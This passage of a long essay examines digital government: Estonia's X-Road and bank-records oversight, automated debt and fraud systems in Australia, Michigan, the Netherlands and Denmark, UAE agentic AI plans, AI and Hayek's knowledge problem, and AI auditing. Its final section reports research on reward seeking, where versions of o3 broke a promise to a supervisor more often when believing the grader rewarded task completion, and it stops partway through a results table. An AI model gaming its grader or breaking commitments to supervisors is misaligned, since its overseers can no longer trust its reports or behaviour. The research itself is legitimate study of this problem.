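Finland has more than four times Estonia's population and far more old systems. It opened its own exchange based on X-Road in 2015, and in 2017 the two countries founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions to develop the software jointly. They connected their networks in 2018. Iceland later joined.

Finnish agencies were slower to adopt X-Road, partly because many already had direct connections that worked. The software works in a larger country, but it is less useful where it replaces something adequate. Finland's experience supports the view that having few old systems helped Estonia start quickly. But that doesn't explain why Estonia has kept X-Road for 25 years, during which it has built up many old systems.

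Ukraine had about 30 times Estonia's population when it launched Trembita, a data exchange that uses related Estonian technology. Kyrgyzstan has run a version of X-Road called Tunduk since 2018. Neither country had Estonia's level of trust in government, so a state can evidently adopt the technology without that trust. But installing the software doesn't create independent courts or a chancellor who investigates misuse. A government with weak oversight could use the same network to collect information on its opponents more efficiently.

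### The bank records affair

In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, reported that state agencies had been obtaining people's bank records without a clear legal basis. The agencies used the Enforcement Register, which lets officials send requests to banks electronically, and made tens of thousands of queries between January 2024 and February 2025. Only some of these were for full account statements. European Network of Ombudsmen's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025) reports that officials viewed 2,000 statements without a legal basis.

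According to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*, every agency with access to the old system automatically got access to the register that replaced it in 2024. The government had not adopted the rules that were supposed to come first. The laws the agencies relied on were ambiguous, internal checks were a formality, and there were no outside checks. Account holders couldn't see the queries, so the usual deterrent to misuse was also missing.

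The bank LHV is claiming €247 million from the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, for 1,289 cases of access since 2020, according to Baltic News' *Estonia’s banks following LHV’s claim before taking action*. The unit insists that it followed the law, but LHV disagrees. The claim is for about €190,000 per case, which seems very high, but the dispute could establish what the law allowed.

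The government adopted the missing rules within a week of Madise's proposal, and in August it proposed connecting every agency that uses the register to the data tracker. It also drafted a law to limit access, but ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that Madise still considered the draft unconstitutional, because a bank statement can reveal as much about a person as surveillance. Until parliament changed the law, neither the tax authority nor the Financial Intelligence Unit could get bank data through the register.

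The affair is good evidence that Estonia's oversight works, though it worked late. Liberties (2026), a report by a civil liberties network, similarly describes the Chancellor and the courts as safeguards while ministries pushed for security and efficiency. Madise has also warned about the Financial Intelligence Unit's plan to combine data from several registers and screen everyone in them for signs of money laundering. X-Road would not prevent this, because keeping databases separate protects people only as long as the law forbids officials to merge them.

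### A small circle of specialists

X-Road has a link to Soviet cybernetics. Kattel and Raudla trace Cybernetica, one of the companies behind it, to the Institute of Cybernetics at Estonia's Academy of Sciences. The same few institutions and firms have supplied much of the expertise ever since. In 2013, for example, the government hired a former head of Nortal, one of the country's largest software companies, as its chief information officer.

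This made it easier to act quickly, but it left few people who had not helped build the system in a position to criticise it. Kattel and Raudla observe that a tight-knit elite has guided policy and that few ideas have come from ordinary citizens. Kattel and Mergel add that Estonia succeeded partly because its networks stayed informal, so it can't easily write down what made them work and pass it on when the original members retire.

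People outside this circle helped uncover some of the most serious flaws in the identity card. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, noticed that two cards had similar public keys, which should not happen if each chip creates its own. Postimees reports that the manufacturer had set up the police's machines to create keys outside the chips, where someone could in theory have copied them. About 12,500 such cards were still in use when the authorities gave their owners two weeks to replace them. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes a separate manufacturing fault that made it possible to recover one card's entire secret key.

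Parsovs told the University of Tartu that very similar incidents had happened more than once, which suggested that the authorities weren't learning from them. He still considers the card safer than the phone-based alternatives, through which fraudsters trick dozens of people a month out of money.

Decentralisation also creates a weakness in an emergency, because each agency has to prepare a backup of its own systems and some don't. By June 2026, only 13 of 122 critical systems could operate from outside the country, according to the auditor general (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips*). This matters because Estonia is preparing for a possible Russian invasion. *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) describes a planned cloud copy of the state's systems that would let the government work from abroad. A stronger central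 office would probably help here.

### AI services in 2026

Estonia's unemployment fund has used a machine-learning model called OTT since 2020. The model estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work and to lose it again, and lists the ten factors that matter most in that person's case. It draws on five years of data from the fund and other registers, so it depends on the state's ability to share records. A counsellor makes the decision. The Chancellor's staff watched counsellors use OTT in 2024 and found no violation of clients' rights, but recommended that the fund explain the model better on its website.

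The government now plans to give digital identities to AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, so that it can trace their decisions, according to Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) also covers the plan. This would be a natural extension of the existing system. Without a separate identity, an agent's queries could appear in the logs under the name of the official or agency it worked for, and a citizen checking the data tracker wouldn't know that an AI agent had accessed their data. An identity would fix that but, like an official's card, wouldn't prove that there was a good reason to access the data.

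## Have automated decisions repeated the earlier failures?

Estonia's unemployment fund leaves the final decision to a counsellor, but in the 2010s Australia and Michigan used computers to accuse people of owing money, often before any official had checked the accusation. Officials largely repeated earlier mistakes. They relied on records that left out important facts, and they had financial reasons to ignore complaints. Automation let them repeat a mistake thousands of times a week, and people who received a demand had to prove they owed nothing.

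### How Robodebt created false debts

Suppose an Australian earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the remaining 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The tax office has only her annual total, A$26,000. Under Robodebt, the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that began in 2015, the welfare agency's computers divided such totals by 26. That gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

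If the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$425. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Her total income is right, but averaging has moved half of it into the months when she had no job. The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but such people seldom claim unemployment benefits. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the later inquiry, recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" when he warned about the flaw in 2017.

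Officials had compared tax records with benefit claims for years. When the two didn't match, staff usually asked the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference with payslips or bank statements, some of them years old. If the recipient couldn't, the agency kept the averaged figure. The agency had previously handled about 20,000 such cases a year. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

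*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

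### Why the scheme lasted until 2019

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. It found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging might not be lawful, but that the proposal Cabinet received said no change in the law was needed. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

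Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected the use of income averaging. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal, so each decision helped only one person and Robodebt continued. Ministers didn't stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, when a Federal Court case forced them to.

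The government had expected to save A$1.5 billion, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. An initial settlement in 2020 cancelled or refunded the debts and provided A$112 million in compensation. The victims' lawyers reopened the settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will probably wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

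Two of the older causes explain much of this. The tax office's yearly total lacked the local knowledge in payslips, which showed when a person had worked. Officials also gave Cabinet a more comfortable account than the one they had received, much as Soviet managers did with their ministries. The reversed burden of proof was new on this scale, and it made it possible to raise debts so quickly. When staff had to contact an employer before raising a debt, that work limited how many false debts they could create.

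### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had made the same arithmetic mistake two years earlier. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare people's weekly claims with the wages employers reported for a whole quarter. MiDAS spread those wages evenly across the quarter, so someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job appeared to earn $500 a week for all 13 weeks.

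*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what claimants say happened next. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, which many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. The questionnaire didn't explain the suspicion. Failing to answer within ten days, or choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. Somebody who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest.

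Grant Bauserman at least saw the accusation in time to contest it. As the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts, the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

The state eventually reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

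| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93%, reported by the Associated Press (2017), comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases decided by computer alone. Neither figure means that nearly everyone accused had been paid correctly. The state said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but they should not have faced the fourfold penalty.

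Investigators seem to have helped, although their cases may have differed from the rest. They still got 44% of them wrong. One reason is that a human check adds little if the person applies the same faulty rule as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in a batch of cases that had involved staff.

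Money probably made the agency slow to notice its false accusations. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that auditors had criticized it for missing overpayments. The claimants say that the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016, and that the agency left more than 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. An agency that profits from false accusations has the same sort of incentive as a hospital paid for deleting names from its waiting list, but treating a failure to respond as an admission of guilt was new.

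State law now forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer has identified. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom Carr counts as wrongly accused.

The same federal court wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed fixed rules and Robodebt relied on division, so these cases are better evidence of how governments use automated accusations than of what modern AI can do.

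Better software alone would not remove the danger, because fraud is fairly rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest claims. It would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims would be honest. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a fine without further review.

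### Two Dutch systems

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did similar harm even though officials stayed involved. From about 2005 to 2019 the tax office wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, by an early estimate, and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from each. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a parent received €10,000 in benefits but paid only €900 of her €1,000 share, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back. Families lost their homes, and the authorities took some of their children into care.

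The computer was used to choose whom to investigate. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores but could not see what had produced the score. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled that this was discriminatory. Officials and the law determined what happened to the people selected. Politicians had demanded a crackdown after a widely reported fraud in 2013, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

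Pressure for visible results and a centre that ignored bad news were therefore old causes, but the unexplained score was newer. An official who doesn't know why a computer picked a family can't easily tell whether the reason was bad, and may assume there must be something to find. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later. Dutch voters could keep the government and the system and still expect compensation for the victims, which Indonesians under Suharto could not.

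Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two individuals sued the state over the other Dutch system, SyRI, which linked government records to look for benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 the Hague District Court announced in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because its use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had argued that the law contained enough safeguards. Nazir writes in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* that officials used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a substantial risk of discrimination.

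The SyRI ruling resembles the German census judgment of 1983, since both courts objected to people losing track of what the state did with their data. But SyRI also used a secret risk model, so even someone who knew which records the state had combined could not check the conclusion. The court stopped the system because nobody could verify it, and did not have to find that it had falsely accused anyone. This protected people earlier than in Australia or Michigan, where the courts acted only after people had been harmed.

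### Danish tax returns

Denmark's tax office fills in most of a person's tax return automatically, using wages reported by employers and interest reported by banks. It sends out the result each spring, and the return becomes final if the person doesn't change it by the deadline. Not responding therefore has consequences in Denmark too, but people can see the figures first, and those figures come from the organisations that made the payments.

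Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested the system in an experiment published in 2011. The Danish tax office thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found almost nothing to correct in the income that employers and banks had reported. People failed to declare more than a third of the income they had to report themselves. The random selection makes this strong evidence, although the auditors could have missed an employer's mistake that nobody else had noticed.

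The same tax office failed badly with another automated system, so Danish honesty or skilful officials can't fully explain why the tax returns worked. In 2013 it launched EFI to collect debts owed to hundreds of public bodies, whose records were inconsistent. It shut EFI down in 2015 after lawyers found that the system had collected debts unlawfully, including some that were too old to enforce. The tax returns worked better because most of the figures arrived in a standard form and taxpayers could easily correct them.

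Australia has since moved closer to this approach. Employers now report wages to the tax office every payday. The welfare agency uses those reports to fill in claimants' income, so it no longer has to guess which fortnight someone was paid in.

### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has much larger plans. Its Cabinet launched FedAI on 25 November 2026, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Federal bodies can use this shared platform to build and run AI agents without each setting up its own system. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Cabinet also approved a strategy to move 50% of government sectors, services and processes to AI agents within two years. Seventeen partners have joined, including Microsoft, IBM and Google Cloud. The government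 also plans to train more than 80,000 employees, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). Dubai has separately approved 93 agents.

These are announcements and preparations, not results. An approved agent may handle thousands of cases a day or none. The 50% target is hard to interpret until the government explains what it is counting. A ministry with 100 services could meet the target by moving the 50 least used ones to AI agents, even if they account for only 5% of its cases. This is a familiar risk under Goodhart's law. The deadline is also vague. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) already gave it as two years in August, so progress reports will need a fixed date as well as a fixed list of services.

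No independent evaluation seems to exist yet, as the strategy was approved only recently. Earlier British trials show why one would be useful. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department evaluated its own pilot of the same software and found some time savings but no good evidence that productivity had risen. Today's agents are far more capable, so those results are a poor guide to what the UAE can achieve, but a government that relies on its staff's estimates could easily overstate the benefits again.

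Albania has made the boldest claim, with few results so far. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services, as a "minister" meant to keep corruption out of public contracts. The title was largely symbolic, since Rama remained responsible for Diella. EFE's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that had developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid rigging. The allegation concerns people at the agency and is not evidence that Diella mishandled a contract. It does illustrate a limit of the idea, because the software depends on officials who can still take bribes.

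AI may not be choosing the winners of public contracts in Albania yet. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister describes bringing AI into public procurement as a goal for the following autumn. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) questions who is in charge when algorithms shape the government's decisions, and sees too little oversight. Before AI is introduced, an outside auditor could record how many firms bid for each contract, how often only one does, and how prices compare with estimates. Without those figures, Albania will find it hard to prove that AI has reduced corruption, even if it has.

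## Can AI collect the knowledge that central offices lacked?

The UAE wants AI agents to run services whose goals officials have already set. In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the Financial Times, went much further and suggested that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time, according to the extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning, but unevenly. It can gather many of the scattered facts that planners used to lack, and it can learn some skills that nobody can put into words. It helps much less with knowledge that people gain only by trying something, because one planner is likely to try too few things.

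### When should headquarters decide?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a company with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Each manager first decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters and the managers then bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, so she keeps more of what her effort earns and has more reason to make the effort.

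If she can't pass on her local knowledge, she should own the café. Headquarters couldn't use the ovens well without her, so taking them away would weaken her incentives without strengthening its own. This is a formal version of Hayek's argument. AI could change the result by turning her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and by letting headquarters take in more of that data at once. Central ownership then produces more in total if:

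λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

- N is the number of managers, each with one café.
- K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process in each round of decisions.
- α is what a little extra effort by a manager would earn if she ran her café alone, as a share of what it would earn if she worked with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the number of times more that this effort earns when headquarters coordinates her café with others. It is at least 1.

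Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.4. The second bracket is then 1 + 0.4 × 11 ÷ 9, or about 1.49. If headquarters can process only five cafés, λ must exceed 2 × 1.49, or 2.98, so coordination has to nearly triple the return on effort. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, λ only has to exceed 1.49. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might still be worthwhile at lower values of λ.

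Part of that fall comes from the harsh assumption that when headquarters owns a café it can't process, the manager gets nothing from the part of the bargain that depends on the two of them working together. If she got the ordinary, uncoordinated return instead, the threshold would fall only from 1.98 to 1.49. More processing capacity would still favour the centre, but by much less.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit several limits. They think people still read faces and handle objects better than machines do, and that AI does worst on rare cases and unusual tastes. Local control is also better where messages take too long to arrive, as with a rover on Mars, or where the law requires a human judge or pilot. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

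Most of their evidence for centralisation predates modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. By their figures, the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Computers probably contributed to this rise, but chains can also grow through mergers or cheap imports. Stock levels and dough-mixing schedules are also among the easiest things to manage from a distance.

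### Can knowledge travel the other way?

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could give local café owners the know-how to do without a chain, because headquarters has tacit knowledge of its own, for example about marketing and suppliers, while much of the local work is already written down in the franchise manual. With AI, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock about as well as a large company. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread too fast for headquarters to keep it to themselves, noting that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

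In the café model, this would raise α. If managers could earn 80% of the return alone rather than 40%, the threshold with ten cafés and full processing capacity would rise from 1.49 to 1.98. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards from the centre, but think centralisation will still prevail where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Both effects are plausible, and their balance should vary with the work, because a rail timetable needs far more coordination than a restaurant menu.

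### From a café chain to a state

The model is about firms, and Goldfarb doubts that it supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. One reason for doubt is that if a government bans private cafés, α falls to zero because a manager can earn nothing alone. With full processing capacity, any λ above 1 then favours central ownership, so removing people's alternatives strengthens the formula's case for central control even though the planners have learned nothing new. The model also assumes that everyone agrees at the start on who owns what, but governments have usually nationalised cafés without such agreement.

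The planner's task is also harder in a larger country. If a country has a million workplaces and the government can process 100,000 of them, λ must exceed about 14 when α is 0.4.

A state that owned everything would also struggle to measure λ, because it would have no outside prices or rivals by which to judge whether coordination was worthwhile. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI doesn't remove the need for such prices. That seems right for a whole economy, but a health service or a railway that uses AI can still buy most of what it needs at outside prices.

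The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a more basic objection in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, arguing that even an AI that could do all the market's calculations would leave a central authority with too much power. By his account, Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible from Ukraine, where five million people died. Accurate harvest reports might have saved lives during China's Great Leap Forward if the leadership had wanted to act on them, but in Ukraine they would have helped the government find more grain to take.

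Myerson (2026) similarly warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could concentrate power enough to undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. This danger can't arise in the café model because headquarters' only purpose there is to share in the proceeds.

### A simulation that the planner could hardly lose

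Fernández Salguero's June 2026 simulation compared a computer planner with two artificial markets, and the planner performed much better. Its average loss in the first ten economies was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market, which had larger reserves and steadier prices than the other. The planner also outperformed the markets in 100 further economies. After a simulated fuel shock, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, and the better market left 67% unmet.

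Much of this follows from the simulation's design. Only the planner had the table of production inputs. The simulation also assigned 140 firms at random to 150 sectors, which leaves about 59 sectors empty on average, and no firm could move into an empty one. A rule raised the planner's supplies of essential goods towards 94% of demand, but the markets had no equivalent, such as rationing or emergency purchases. The score included violations of people's rights, but the program fixed the planner's violations at zero. Running 100 more economies couldn't correct for any of this, since they all came from the same program.

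The simulated planner had accurate figures for every sector's capacity and an estimate of demand that was off by only about 3%. It also received local information that the program had already collected and averaged. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that this assembles the very knowledge that Hayek thought planners couldn't centralise. The simulation therefore assumes that most of the problem of collecting knowledge has already been solved.

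### Scattered facts

AI has made the most progress in collecting facts that somebody knows but no central office has. Older databases could hold only what fitted their fields, whereas language models can read letters, case notes and transcripts. New York, for example, could have used an AI system to interview all its fire chiefs about why a company should stay open and to take their answers into account.

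AI greatly loosens Ashby's limit on regulation but does not remove it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that by 2025 a model could consider up to a couple of thousand pages at once. If a welfare ministry had 20 million household files of ten pages each, a model could read them all in 100,000 separate passes, which is practical because many copies can run at the same time. But each pass would cover only 200 households. To see how a rent subsidy in one city affected homelessness in a neighboring city, the ministry would need to combine the results through summaries or searches, and either could leave out the detail that mattered.

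The facts also have to reach the system. No AI, however intelligent, could have worked out fortnightly incomes from the annual totals that Robodebt used. Payday wage reports largely fixed the problem without AI. AI can make such reports cheaper to produce and check, but people must still be willing to supply them.

### Skills that nobody can write down

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines used Hayek's argument to oppose centralised AI, writing that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately by those who acquired it". The company sells tools for customising AI models, so it has a commercial reason to think knowledge should stay with its customers. DBx (2026), an economics blogger, quotes the passage from the Wall Street Journal and agrees. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post answering Sandbu, makes much the same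 point about planners.

However, AI can now acquire tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi thought that learning the theory of the motor car could never replace a driver's skill. That is still true, but self-driving cars now carry paying passengers because they learned largely from examples. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* concedes the point about cars but disputes that AI can do the same for markets.

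AI can transfer office skills too. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond covered more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom got an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most and the best workers hardly gained, which suggests that the assistant was passing on what the best workers did. The company could now own part of a skill it used to lose when an employee left, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model requires. But the knowledge went to other front-line workers rather than to a head office, which fits Goldfarb's reply. The assistant was far weaker than the models of 2026.

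The Cosmos Institute gives the counterexample of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She notices his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time, but couldn't list these cues if asked. A model would learn only from what somebody had chosen to record, which might include a transcript of the conversation but not the handshake.

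This is a fair warning about records, but it doesn't show that AI can't do the job. Cameras and microphones can record much more than a transcript does, and a model can learn from which loans went bad without anyone naming the cues. The essay also says that AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games", but one reader replied on the Cosmos Institute site that predictions of this kind have fared poorly over the past decade. A bank could test this directly by randomly assigning similar applicants to its managers or to an AI system and comparing the share of loans that went bad.

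That test works because a loan that goes bad does so within a few years. Judgement will be harder for AI to learn where results are slow, rare or disputed, as in forestry or child protection. People with experience have the same difficulty, so this is a better reason to make such decisions easy to reverse than to leave them to experienced people.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In 1979 Sony launched the Walkman, although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. The Cosmos Institute argues that better data would not have helped, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing one.

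AI can create knowledge. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) points out that it is solving mathematical problems that had stumped researchers for decades. But a mathematician can check a proof without asking the public, while a company learns whether people want a product only by offering it. AI agents can now trade, so Davidson is too strict in treating AI as something that works before and outside the market and therefore can't reach this kind of knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic let a model run a small shop. The model lost money and made some absurd decisions, but it was learning from real customers, and Anthropic later reported better results from a second round.

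If AI can take part in trial and error, the remaining problem is how many separate decision-makers there are. Suppose an odd but good idea has a 10% chance of appealing to any one of them. With 20 independent firms, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 10% for a single planner. But if all 20 firms ask the same AI model for advice, they may be little more likely to try the idea than a single planner, so a market can lose this advantage too. In 2023, Acemoglu raised the related concern that a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from one model.

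A planner could try to predict the results instead. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that AI is unlikely to predict complex systems accurately, because their parts influence one another. Such interactions don't always prevent accurate prediction, since the weather involves them too and AI now forecasts it well for several days ahead. But the forecast doesn't change the weather. If a planner announced that rye bread would be popular next year, bakers and customers would react, so the planner would also have to predict their reaction.

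In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) concludes that AI can improve planning by firms and governments, but that it works best within a competitive economy with real prices. AI may also make those prices less informative. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents. Users of tin could then see the price rise without knowing whether tin was scarce or some trading programs had changed strategy. Hayek thought users didn't need to know why the price had risen, but he assumed the cause was a change in the supply of tin or the demand for it.

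Few governments want to plan a whole economy. Another reader of the Cosmos Institute essay observed that its arguments are compatible with far more centralisation than exists today. A health service could use AI to track every free bed in the country and decide where ambulances should go, while letting hospitals try different ways of treating patients. If it also required every hospital to follow the same model's advice, it would lose what it could learn from those different treatments.

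## Can AI overcome gaming, official resistance and missing consent?

A health service that used AI to track every free bed would still need its hospitals to report beds honestly. AI can make false reports harder to hide because it can check every record instead of a sample. It helps less with official resistance, since a ministry that replaced its staff with AI would lose the officials who refuse unlawful orders along with those who protect their own power. Missing consent is the hardest of the three problems. AI can persuade people to agree, but agreement obtained that way is weak evidence that they accept what their government does.

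### Auditing every record

Random checks of 5% of returns deter cheating only if the penalty is at least 20 times the gain. If AI checked every return and caught just half of the false ones, a penalty of twice the gain would be enough.

American food aid may soon provide a test. Under a 2025 law, states must pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027 if their payment errors reach 6% of the total paid out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a system that reads each case file before the first payment. For example, it might compare the wages a caseworker entered with the applicant's payslip and flag any difference for a reviewer. Many states already use statistical risk scores, which pick out cases likely to contain an error but can't show the reviewer where to look.

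In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above the 6% limit. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it, risk scores alone 25, and the two together 26. Where risk scores worked both alone and combined with AI flags, using them alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

These results depend on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that 80% of flags point to real errors, that reviewers correct 80% of those, and that each flag takes five minutes to check. A hundred flags would then take 500 minutes and fix 64 errors, or about eight minutes per error. Nobody has yet measured these rates on real case files. The system also can't detect income that an applicant never mentioned, which is one reason AI flags alone were not enough in eight jurisdictions.

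There is little evidence from real audits. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research on language models, describes a government payroll audit in which ChatGPT matched regulations to accounting records with 96% accuracy and cut checking time by 83%. At that rate it would still get 4,000 of every 100,000 entries wrong, though newer models should do better. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) proposes an AI auditor that would continuously check the decisions Greek public bodies publish online. Journalists and citizens could use it too, so ministers couldn't decide which problems to look for.

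### When the people being audited also have AI

State employees carry out the reviews used to calculate the food aid error rate, and some have skewed the results. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle claims that they had used a consultant's methods to make their error rates look lower. A state could now have an AI system read each file as a federal auditor would and flag anything suspicious.

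Some English ambulance services were caught altering their response times because the number of calls recorded dropped suddenly just after the eight-minute mark, but a program could easily invent times that followed a smooth curve. Inspectors would then need a record that the service couldn't edit, such as the phone company's log or the vehicle's location data. AI makes it practical to check the reported time of every call against such records, but only if someone outside the service keeps them.

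A state can game a measure while keeping every record accurate. The food aid error rate covers only the benefits a state pays, so wrongly refusing a family doesn't raise it. A state could use AI to find the applicants most likely to cause errors and keep asking them for documents until some gave up. An auditor who read all the remaining files would find nothing wrong. Chohlas-Wood therefore recommends tracking delays, paperwork and access to benefits as well as the error rate.

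### AI administrators can game their own measures

An AI system has no bonus to protect, but developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores its work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system may learn to do whatever scores well instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the results which of the two it has learned.

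In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what a grader rewards from what a developer wants by changing a model's beliefs about both. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

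| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
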